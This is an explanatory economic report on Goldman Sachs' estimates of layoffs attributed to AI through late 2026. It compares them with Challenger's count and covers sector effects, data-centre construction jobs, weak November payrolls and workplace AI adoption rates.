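The bank's December figures cover AI's effects so far. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total for the same period is 193,226. Goldman evidently doesn't just copy Challenger's count, but both counts rely on what companies say and show very few AI-attributed cuts in October.

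In addition to using this count, Goldman's economists found that AI was holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that used more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment. Goldman calls the relationship statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Technology companies, for example, use a lot of AI but also hired too many people during the pandemic.

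As of June, the bank estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Over a year that is 132,000 jobs, or 0.1% of 125 million jobs, far too few to show up in national productivity growth. This is consistent with Oxford Economics' view that AI was not replacing workers on a significant scale, though designers and call-centre staff could still have suffered real losses.

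AI is also creating work elsewhere. Goldman estimates that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend since 2022, though these jobs end when construction does. The broader jobs market had weakened by early December. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One month's figure doesn't establish a downturn, but Briggs would expect companies to replace more people during one.

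Oxford Economics qualified its January conclusion by warning that the productivity picture "could change quickly" if AI kept developing rapidly and a wide range of firms adopted it fast. By December, 25% of US workplaces were using AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Adoption was still uneven. It was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, while its growth had slowed at workplaces with fewer than ten employees.
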